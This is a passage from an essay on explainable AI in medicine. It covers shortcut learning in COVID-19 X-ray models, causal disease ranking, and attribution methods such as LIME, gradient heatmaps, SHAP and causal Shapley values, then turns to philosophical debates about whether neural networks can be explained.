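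The maps and altered images only suggested which features mattered, so the researchers edited X-rays to check. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds. These edits are interventions, so they show that the markers and the patient's position affected the outputs.

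An external test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. The scanner model, for example, could still be right 80% of the time at a new hospital if staff there also used portable scanners mainly for the sickest patients. The performance that remained in Valencia may likewise have come from something other than the lungs. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, although they did not measure that share directly.

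DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent" (*Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis*). At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research.

Researchers have found similar shortcuts in other areas of medicine. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) cites a melanoma model whose predictions were associated with surgeons' ink marks on the skin. An interview in *Causality in digital medicine* describes networks that used bandages to classify skin lesions.

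### Ranking diseases by probability or by cause

*Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) criticizes diagnostic programs for ranking diseases by how probable they are given the patient's symptoms and history, when a doctor wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms. Its example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, but it is unlikely to be causing these symptoms, and angina is a better diagnosis.

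They proposed ranking diseases by expected disablement, the number of the patient's symptoms we would expect to disappear if we cured only that disease. With invented numbers for the smoker, the two rankings disagree.

| | Emphysema | Angina |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he has the disease | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability that curing it would stop the chest pain | 0 | 0.35 |
| Probability that curing it would stop the nausea | 0 | 0.20 |
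| Probability that curing it would stop the fatigue | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Expected disablement (sum of the last three rows) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A second measure, expected sufficiency, counts the symptoms we would expect to remain if we removed every other possible cause. The two measures gave almost identical results.

Richens and colleagues compared the rankings on 1,671 written cases, using the same model of how diseases and symptoms are related for both. Ranking by cause placed the true disease higher in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%. It improved the accuracy of the top-ranked disease by only 2.5 percentage points, but the gain was larger further down the list.

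They also gave each of 44 doctors at least 50 of the cases. The doctors listed as many possible diseases as they liked, and the programs gave lists of the same length. The true disease was on 71.4% of the doctors' lists, 72.5% of the lists ranked by probability, and 77.3% of the lists ranked by cause. Ranking by cause outscored 32 of the doctors.

This result depends heavily on the disease model. Doctors and epidemiologists built it, so the program did not have to discover causal knowledge itself. The model also assumes that each disease acts independently and never suppresses a symptom.

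Suppose a patient has two diseases, each with a 50% chance of causing a cough. Then 75% of people with both diseases cough, and 50% of people with only one do. If this patient is coughing, the chance that curing the first disease would stop the cough is one in three (0.25/0.75), because the first disease alone causes a third of the coughs in people with both. But if diseases could also suppress coughs in some people, the same percentages would fit any answer between one third and two thirds, and patient data alone could not determine the right one.

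The test cases were a reasonable way to test diagnosis, but they also favoured a ranking designed to find causes. Each described a typical patient with a particular disease, and the correct answer was the disease behind the symptoms. Emphysema would count as a wrong answer for a smoker who had it but whose symptoms came from another disease. The study did not test the program on real patients. Richens, Lee and Johri (2021), in *Author Correction*, disclosed that all three worked for Babylon Health, after originally declaring no competing interests.

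Later researchers have combined causal models with neural networks. *Interpretable Severity Scoring of Pelvic Trauma Through Automated Fracture Detection* (Chen, Dreizin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a network finds pelvic fractures on CT scans and a causal model based on clinical practice then grades how unstable the pelvis is. The system also shows which missed or misclassified fractures would change the grade. A radiologist can check each step, which helps because the network could still rely on shortcuts to find fractures.

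### Shortcuts in the models of 2025 and 2026

Shortcuts remain a recognised problem in medical imaging, according to *Beyond Classification* (2026). Many newer models are multimodal (they can take both images and text), and the text may let them answer a question about an image without using the image.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They rewrote questions to remove a cue while keeping the medical content and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points when they removed differences in option length, 3.50 points when they removed absolute or conspicuous wording, and 4.77 points when they removed cues from spatial words and prepositions.

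Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Models that saw only the text got 5.21% of these right, and models that saw only the answer options got 12.33%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the set probably favours questions that models get wrong without the image. Wang and colleagues caution that their results do not mean models never use images. But scores that depend on cues such as the correct answer being the longest option overstate how well a model would do in a hospital, where those cues are absent.

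Another way to test whether a model uses an image is to replace the image with a mismatched one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a case in which performance was better with mismatched images than with the right ones, even though the questions should have required the image. It also notes that models trained only on medical text often outperform models trained on both images and text, possibly because the image data are of lower quality.

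*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes a training method called CORAL, which pairs an image with a similar one that has a different correct answer. This discourages the model from giving the same answer whatever the image shows. CORAL may not be enough to make the model use the right part of the image, since two similar X-rays with different diagnoses may also have different markers.

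## 2016 to 2026: what feature attributions and counterfactual explanations measure

DeGrave and colleagues had to edit X-rays to confirm which features their COVID-19 detectors relied on. Since 2016, researchers have developed methods that can search for such features automatically. Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would change the output. Both explain the model rather than the disease, and researchers disagree about what some attribution scores show about the model.

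### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs. For an image, it works like this:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
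3. Run the original model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the original image.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the outputs from which patches are visible, using only a few patches. The coefficient of each patch is its score.

LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the original model's output for copy z, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

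Suppose one patch of a scanner image covers exactly the marker. The model flags every copy that shows this patch and clears the others, so LIME correctly gives the patch a score of 1 and all other patches a score of 0. Greying out a patch is an intervention on the image, so the usual link between markers and lung opacities does not affect the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations help people notice that a classifier is using a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled new photographs "wolf" whenever they had snow or a light background. The researchers showed ten of its outputs, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as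 a feature it might be using. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a few may have noticed the snow by looking at the pictures again.

Another experiment used a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It correctly classified 94.0% of the posts held back from training but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites, because it relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers. A second classifier, trained without many of these words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. When people with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers, most chose the second, which did better on the websites, even though the first did better on the held-back posts.

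LIME can only find features that its patches can express. It cannot explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, since no single patch is responsible. The linear formula may also fit badly. Because the copies are random, a second run may give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 study of LIME, lists this sampling as one source of the method's uncertainty.

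Afroogh and colleagues argue more generally that a simple stand-in is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if it matched the original model completely, the original would no longer be a black box. This seems too pessimistic, since we can measure how well LIME's formula predicts the model's outputs for the copies. But those copies are X-rays with grey patches, and the formula may predict the outputs less well for the X-rays a hospital actually takes.

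### Gradient heatmaps

A neural network usually computes a score for each possible label, and the score changes smoothly as the pixels change. A gradient heatmap shows how much the score S would change if someone altered each pixel xᵢ very slightly:

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Measuring only the effect of very small changes can give the wrong impression of how much a feature matters. Suppose a network's score for "flag" depends only on the brightness of the marker. The score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. If the marker in an image has a brightness of 1, dimming it slightly has no effect, so the gradient is 0. But erasing the marker would reduce the score from 1 to 0.

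A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel. Here the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the marker's score is (1 − 0) × (2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1. The score depends on the baseline, and would be 0 if the baseline image already had a bright marker.

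Researchers designed other methods to produce clearer pictures. GradCAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network to make a coarse map of important regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, and guided GradCAM combines the two methods.

### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

A heatmap can look clear without being faithful to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of several image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what each network learned, so a faithful heatmap should change.

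| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed |
| GradCAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | The map stayed almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | The map stayed almost the same |
| Integrated gradients | The map looked similar, but its pattern of positive and negative scores changed |

A second test used networks trained to memorise images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks reproduced the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it might for a network that had learned to read digits.

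Adebayo and colleagues compared the unchanged maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. An outline of the animal in a photograph looks like a sensible explanation to a person. Similarly, a map that traces the ribs and lungs on an X-ray would look reassuring to a doctor, but it would be the same whether the model responded to the lungs or the marker.

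A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the results depend on the images. It used artificial tasks in which each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for an untrained one. A method that fails the original test can therefore still work for some tasks, but a user cannot tell from a plausible guided backpropagation map alone whether their task is one of them.

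Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because the test can only show that a map depends on the weights, and such a map could still highlight the wrong region.

Usually nobody knows the correct explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) calls this the ground-truth problem. It proposes checking first whether each method gives consistent results across related cases, and then whether different methods agree. The first check is needed because several methods can agree and all be wrong. Agreement is a fair test only if the methods answer the same question, and two versions of the most popular attribution method answer different ones.

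### How SHAP divides the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output.

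Imagine learning the values of the features one at a time. Each new value may change the output we expect, and the feature gets credit for the change. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

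Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of dividing the credit has three properties they considered desirable:

- The scores add up to the difference between the output and the average.
- A missing feature gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

This result does not determine how to calculate v(S). Most models cannot run with missing features, so someone has to decide how to fill them in. Two methods are common. The first is to condition on the known features, which means using the values that usually occur with them. The second is to fill in the missing features using their overall frequencies, regardless of the known features.

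If a scanner image has both an opacity and the marker, the model flags it, so the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| Known features | Expected output, conditioning | Expected output, filling in independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Marker | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the second row. If we condition on an opacity being present, the chance of a marker is 80%. If we fill in the marker independently of the opacity, the chance stays at 50%. With two features there are two possible orders, so each order gets a weight of one half.

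Conditioning:

- Opacity: ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.15
- Marker: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 0.35

Filling in independently:

- Opacity: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0
- Marker: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

### True to the data or true to the model

The first version gives the opacity 30% of the credit for a flag it did not cause. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake. They argue that explaining an output means asking what the model would output if we set some of its inputs and left the rest alone. In Pearl's notation, the expected output should be E[f | do(S)], not E[f | S]. Setting one input of a program does not change the others, so this amounts to filling in the missing features independently of the ones we set.

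Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional probabilities, but these are hard to estimate, so they filled in features independently as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional probabilities more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argued that filling in features independently was the correct method and that the more accurate estimates made SHAP worse.

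They also compared the two versions on linear models, where they could calculate what they took to be the true scores, and independent filling came much closer to those scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they defined a feature's true score as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly what independent filling gives for a linear model. Anyone who prefers conditioning would reject that definition.

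In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each version suits a different purpose. They recommend the independent version for explaining a particular model, because it is true to the model. They trained a model on a lending company's records to estimate each applicant's risk of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of SHAP in turn and replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with their average values. The estimated risk fell much further with the independent version, because the conditional version had given credit to features that the model barely used.

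Chen and colleagues recommend conditioning, which is true to the data, when the goal is to learn about the world. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a type of regression that tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Conditioning spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes than the independent version did. But the independent version worked about as well when they used a regression that itself spreads the weight among similar genes. That regression took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

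Conditioning can even give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index got some credit because it is correlated with waist size and the other features. Such credit may help show that a model relies on stand-ins for something its developers left out on purpose, such as race, but it would be misleading as an explanation of why the model gave its output.

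The independent version, however, can require inputs that could not exist. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, filling in one without regard to the other creates pregnant men. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) notes this problem in a related method. The model was never trained on such patients, so we may learn little from its outputs for them about how it behaves on real ones. The scanner example avoids this problem because all four combinations of opacity and marker occur.

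Watson agrees that the two versions answer different questions, one about the model and the other about the system it describes. This is a reasonable way to settle the dispute, as long as nobody takes the second question to be about causes. In the scanner example, conditioning gives the marker 0.35, more than twice as much as the opacity, even though the marker has no effect on a patient's lungs. Attributions that are true to the data reflect its correlations, so a researcher who wants to know which of the highlighted genes matter still has to test them.

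The independent version does not identify the causes of disease either. Janzing and colleagues stress that their causal claims concern only a program's inputs and output, and that in the world outside, the thing being predicted may cause the features.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions controversial, and calculates both for models trained on US census data.

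### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that SHAP should use interventions but apply them to the world instead of the program's inputs. If one feature affects another, setting the first should change the second. A feature can then get credit for its indirect effects, which independent filling always leaves out.

The two hospitals from the earlier discussion of screening off show the difference, because an opacity leads staff to use the portable scanner only at the second hospital. We can treat the opacity there as a single feature that comes before the marker.

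| Version of SHAP | Opacity | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, either hospital | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Filling in independently, either hospital | 0 | 0.50 |
| Causal, first hospital | 0 | 0.50 |
| Causal, second hospital | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Causal, second hospital, with causes always added first | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Only the causal version distinguishes the hospitals. The last row uses a variant that considers only orders in which causes come before their effects, so it attributes all of the opacity's indirect effect to the opacity. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the last two rows may depend on context.

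A model that predicts bicycle rentals illustrates the benefit of causal Shapley values. Two days, one in autumn and one in winter, both have a temperature of 13°C, which is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Independent filling gives the same explanation for both days, whereas causal Shapley values can give the season credit for its effect on the temperature.

The drawback is that someone has to know the causal relations first, because the data from the two hospitals are identical. Bucur, one of the method's inventors, says in his presentation *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* that a partial ordering of the features is enough in practice. He also lists newer work, including Causal SHAP (2025), which adjusts the scores using estimated strengths of causal effects, and a study of deaths among dialysis patients that used causal Shapley values to deal with confounding. *cc-Shapley* (2026)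 also argues that measuring feature importance requires causal context.

Even with the right causal ordering, the scores explain only the model's output, not what caused the opacity.

### What the scores cannot show about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to work out what would happen if a feature were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail completely. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

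- The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output and the average or baseline output.
- The method is linear, so that when one model is the sum of others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks.
- The user has to infer the model's behaviour near the input from the scores.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Under these assumptions, a user may do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether raising a feature's value would raise the output.

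Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from her blood pressure alone. Its average estimate is 0.3, and its estimate for her is 0.5. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the difference between the two estimates, so blood pressure must score 0.2. The score doesn't depend on the slope of the model's curve at her blood pressure, so it would be 0.2 whether a slightly lower blood pressure would raise her estimate or lower it.

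Such scores can still be informative despite the theorem. If we know that the model is linear, we can infer from a positive score for an above-average value that lowering the value would lower the output. The lending experiment by Chen and colleagues used a linear model, so its success does not show that SHAP would guide applicants equally well if the model were a neural network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs changed to answer it. For the patient's blood pressure, that means entering a lower value and seeing how the output changes.

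### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Counterfactual explanations take this more direct approach. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that the bank's model would have approved it if her income had been £5,000 higher. According to Watson, the proposal draws on David Lewis's theory of causation, which considers what happens in the nearest possible world where things are different.

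For a flagged scanner image, the obvious counterfactual is the same image without the marker. It explains why the model flagged the image instead of clearing it. With a real network, however, the counterfactual depends on how one measures the size of a change. Networks can react strongly to changes too slight for people to see, so the smallest change in the pixels might be an invisible pattern from which the doctor learns nothing.

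A single counterfactual also doesn't establish the model's general rule. If the image has an opacity as well as the marker, "the model would clear it without the marker" is consistent with the true rule, but also with a rule that flags only images with both features. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) follows Woodward in requiring an explanation to include a generalisation about other cases. By that standard, one counterfactual is evidence for an explanation but not a complete explanation.

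Counterfactuals can also serve as advice on how to get a different decision, which researchers call recourse. This advice can fail because features affect each other in the real world, which Heskes and colleagues say counterfactual methods tend to ignore. Suppose the bank's model considers both income and time in the current job. The applicant finds a new job that pays £5,000 more, but her time in the job drops to zero and the model refuses her again. The explanation was correct about the model, since it described an applicant with a higher income and everything else unchanged, but she had no way to raise her income without changing anything else.

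### Changing the input and changing the patient

Watson gives a medical example in which a model diagnoses a man called Jack with a rare disease, although he has no symptoms. If the model changes its answer when someone enters a lower heart rate, then Jack's heart rate helps explain the diagnosis. But his heart rate may only be a sign of whatever causes the disease, in which case slowing his heart would change the model's output without making him healthier. It may also be biologically impossible for a patient to have the lower heart rate along with Jack's other measurements.

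The same gap appears with the woman in intensive care whose X-ray shows both an opacity and the marker.

| What someone does | Model's output | Her pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the marker from her image | Clear | Unchanged |
| Takes a new X-ray with a fixed scanner | Clear | Unchanged |
| Cures the pneumonia, but still uses the portable scanner | Flag | Gone |

Watson points out that finding causes inside a model is unusually easy if the model does not change, always gives the same output for the same input, and can be run as often as people like. But if the model predicts a disease, for example, these experiments don't show what causes the disease, because they test only the model.

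Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, argues that counterfactual explanations can provide causal understanding by the standards of Pearl and Woodward, but only within limits. Schuster and Boge say that such explanations can provide causal information when they correspond to interventions. Erasing the marker is an intervention that can show what affects the flag. To find out what would help the patient, someone would have to intervene on her illness or have good evidence from studies that did.

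## 2019 to 2026: philosophers apply theories of explanation to neural networks

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a network's own calculation already explains its output. If they are right, attribution scores and counterfactuals matter less. They hold that four familiar theories of explanation apply to neural networks just as to anything else scientists study. On their view, complexity makes a network's outputs harder to understand but no less explainable.

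Erasmus and colleagues are responding to an argument about medical AI. The most accurate models are often very complex, and many people assume that complex models are less explainable. If people also need an explanation to judge whether to trust a model, then the more accurate a model is, the harder it is to judge. They find this odd, because accuracy should count in a model's favour.

### Why complexity does not rule out an explanation

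Erasmus and colleagues conclude that added detail can make a D-N explanation worse but cannot stop it from being an explanation. Suppose we explain a steel ball's movement across a table by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals and that someone has put a magnet near the ball. If we replaced this simple law with detailed laws of magnetism and motion, and added the friction and the distance to the magnet, the explanation would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow deductively from the premises. Erasmus and colleagues say the same about adding steps to a causal process or parts to a mechanism.

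The argument works less well for statistical explanations, where a new premise can make the event improbable. In Hempel's example, penicillin explains John Jones's recovery only until we add that his infection was resistant to penicillin. Erasmus and colleagues think the expanded set of premises would still explain the event, though less successfully. Hempel would disagree, since he required the premises to make the event highly probable.

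### Four explanations of a breast-density classifier

Their main example is a network that classifies mammograms by breast density, an independent risk factor for cancer. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built it from ResNet-18, a standard image-classifying network with 18 layers. They had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 for training and 8,977 for testing.

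The network agreed with radiologists on 77% of the test images when it chose among four categories (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense), and on 87% when it chose between dense and non-dense. When the hospital tried it in the clinic, the figures were 90% and 94%. Erasmus and colleagues sketch an explanation under each theory.

| Theory | What it explains | What the explanation cites |
|---|---|---|
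| Deductive-nomological | Why the network put an image in a certain category | All the weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the most probable category wins |
| Inductive-statistical | Why the network is usually accurate | The training procedure and the training images |
| Causal-mechanical | Why the network gave its output | The processing of the image in each layer, and the signals between nodes |
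| Mechanistic | Why the network gave its output | The nodes and layers, what they do, and the states in which the process starts and ends |

One could also describe the mechanism at the level of the computer's circuits. Erasmus and colleagues think the explanation can stop at nodes and layers unless there is some sign that the hardware affects the classifications.

### Whether the full calculation answers a why-question

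The D-N explanation of the classifier fits Hempel's symmetry thesis well. Someone who works through the calculation before the hospital runs the network has predicted the output. Doing the same calculation afterwards explains the output, at least by Hempel's standards. Erasmus and colleagues mistakenly list the output value among the premises, which would make the deduction trivial, but they can drop it because the weights and the image are enough to deduce the output.

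It is less clear whether a doctor can learn from the calculation why the network gave one output rather than another. A simpler version of the scanner model might have only three units. It receives a 1 or a 0 for the lung opacity and a 1 or a 0 for the marker. Unit A adds the two numbers, unit B copies the opacity number, and the output unit subtracts B from A. The network flags the image if the result is above 0.5.

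| Opacity | Marker | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Flag |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Clear |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Flag |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Clear |

This network gives the same outputs as the scanner model. The first row is the calculation for the woman in intensive care, whose image has both features. It is a valid deduction from true premises, and anyone could have done it in advance. But it uses the number for the opacity twice, and a doctor who saw only this row could not tell that the two uses cancel out, so she would not learn that the network flagged the image because of the marker.

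To find that out, she could compare the rows or simplify the formula:

(opacity + marker) − opacity = marker

So the answer to her question is only implicit in the weights. It is easy to extract with three units, but nobody could extract it by reading seven million weights.

Opacity plays the same role here as the spell in the table salt example. Erasmus and colleagues say that an irrelevant premise makes a D-N explanation much worse but does not stop it from being an explanation. They add that the complexity of highly accurate networks is not irrelevant. Some of that complexity may still be irrelevant, and the D-N theory offers no way to tell which parts matter.

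### Interpretation as a step from one explanation to another

Erasmus and colleagues would call the simplified formula an interpretation of the original calculation. They define interpretation as turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may concern the same output, or it may also restate what needs explaining. For example, if an explanation of the breast classifier mentions a variable *v*, and someone learns that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the image, they can replace *v* with "white tissue" throughout.

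The simplified formula is exact and applies to every image, but many interpretations apply to only some inputs. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, we can explain its outputs for positive numbers by saying that it returns the number unchanged. LIME's explanations also apply to only some inputs, and they are approximate.

Researchers can also train a decision tree to copy a network's outputs in general. In principle the tree can match the network as closely as they like, but trees that closely match useful networks tend to be very large. A smaller tree is easier to follow but less accurate. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that accuracy can conflict with understanding, though not with explanation.

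They base this distinction on two claims that they find in most recent theories of understanding. To understand something, a person needs an explanation of it and has to grasp that explanation. Whether they grasp it depends on their abilities and background, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without deciding what makes an explanation understandable, but they leave that question open.

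### Páez's objections

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, since something produces every output. He thinks it is false if "explainable" means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output. Erasmus and colleagues intend the second meaning, so they and Páez disagree about whether such descriptions are always available.

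Páez argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well. This shows only that the training data do not determine the weights. Once a hospital has a trained network, the weights are in a file that anyone with access can read, so the objection applies only to people without access.

Páez also denies that a trained network contains laws. Hempel said that a law cannot merely summarise a finite list of particular facts, and Páez thinks a description of the weights is such a list. His argument is hard to accept, because the weights determine an output for every possible image, including images that nobody has taken. Elsewhere in the chapter, Páez says that a model covers infinitely many inputs and outputs and resembles a law of nature.

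He uses that comparison to raise a better objection. Hempel's theory explains particular events, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not say how to explain a law. If a model is like a law, the theory can explain one of its outputs but not its general behaviour. Erasmus and Brunet later turned to Philip Kitcher's theory, in which explanations unify a range of phenomena. According to Páez, their argument still depends on the claim that D-N explanations apply to networks.

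Páez's criticism of the statistical explanation is convincing. Hempel meant his theory to explain particular events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a network's general accuracy. They also do not say how details of the training could serve as statistical laws. The theory would better fit a model that chooses its outputs partly at random, as language models often do when they pick the next word.

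Páez says that causal talk about a network is merely an analogy, since only numbers pass between the nodes. The computer does carry real physical signals, but each run may use different parts of the hardware. This is a reasonable objection to using Salmon's causal theory, which requires physical processes. It does not affect Woodward's causal theory, which depends on whether changing one thing would change another, and Páez agrees that a theory of that kind would suit networks better.

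Erasmus and colleagues chose not to use Woodward's theory because they think it includes practical standards, such as whether an explanation is "deeper or more satisfying". They do not want an output's explainability to depend on such standards. But the theory's central requirement does not depend on what anyone finds satisfying. Erasing the marker changes the scanner model's output regardless of who wants the explanation, so Erasmus and colleagues could have adopted this requirement without giving up their main claim.

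Páez's remaining objection is that someone who could see every weight would still not know how the inputs relate to the output, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this. They would say the person has an explanation but does not understand it.

### Understanding as the aim

Páez concludes that the field should give up the word "explanation" and aim for "understandable AI". In 2019, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, he had given three reasons for shifting the focus to understanding:

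- **Truth:** Scientific explanations have to be true, and he thought true ones were unavailable for opaque models. Understanding can rest partly on falsehoods.
- **Audience:** We expect science students to become experts, but we don't expect a doctor who uses a model to become a computer scientist.
- **Trust:** Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, which also depends on a person's goals and how much risk they are willing to take.

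In the later chapter, he treats understanding as an ability. People understand a model if they can use what they know about it, for instance to work out what it would do in different circumstances or to repair it. This lets researchers test for understanding by observing what people do.

The definition needs refining, because it might include the person who predicts the scanner model's outputs only by running a copy. The philosopher Henk de Regt says that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. That standard excludes the person with the copy but still counts the doctor who knows about the marker as understanding the model.

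A test of understanding should also include questions about how changing an image would affect the model's output. The doctor who believes that the model flags lung opacities would do well on random images but would always be wrong about the effect of adding or removing an opacity.

Páez prefers simple models that approximate the whole original model, such as short decision trees, to explanations of single outputs. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, who gave people a system's advice with different kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did not help people identify the decisive factor or predict the system's advice in new situations. Rules helped them identify the factor but not predict the advice. These results support his doubts about counterfactuals, but by his own standard the rules did not produce much understanding either.

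One of his examples of a simple model, a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, is also unsuitable. The rules performed about as well as some more complex methods, but they predicted strokes directly from patients' data and did not approximate another model. A hospital could use them instead of a black box, so there would be no black box to explain.

Páez agrees with Erasmus and colleagues that people need help to understand networks, but they disagree about whether that help has to include a true explanation. Erasmus and colleagues say that we cannot understand what we cannot explain, while Páez thinks a model that is false but "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, can provide understanding on its own.

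### Classifications mistaken for explanations

Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, argues that people have long interpreted classifications as explanations and that we should keep the two separate. This raises the question of how a simple model that copies a network's outputs can explain anything, since it is itself a classifier. Durán does not favour any particular theory of explanation, but he requires a scientific explanation of a medical AI system to have an explanandum (what is explained), an explanans (what explains it) and an explanatory relation between them.

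Suppose the scanner hospital trains a small decision tree to copy the model's flags. When both the tree and the model flag an image, the hospital has two classifications of it, but the tree's flag doesn't explain the model's unless there is some further connection, such as both responding to the marker. Similarly, when the breast classifier labels an image "dense", the doctor learns which category the image was assigned but not why.

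One could reply that classifying something is often part of explaining it. The D-N explanation of a flag classifies the image as having the marker and adds the general rule that the model flags every image with the marker. This is consistent with Durán's distinction, because the classification explains the flag only when combined with the rule, which supplies the missing relation.

### Simplified explanations as idealisations

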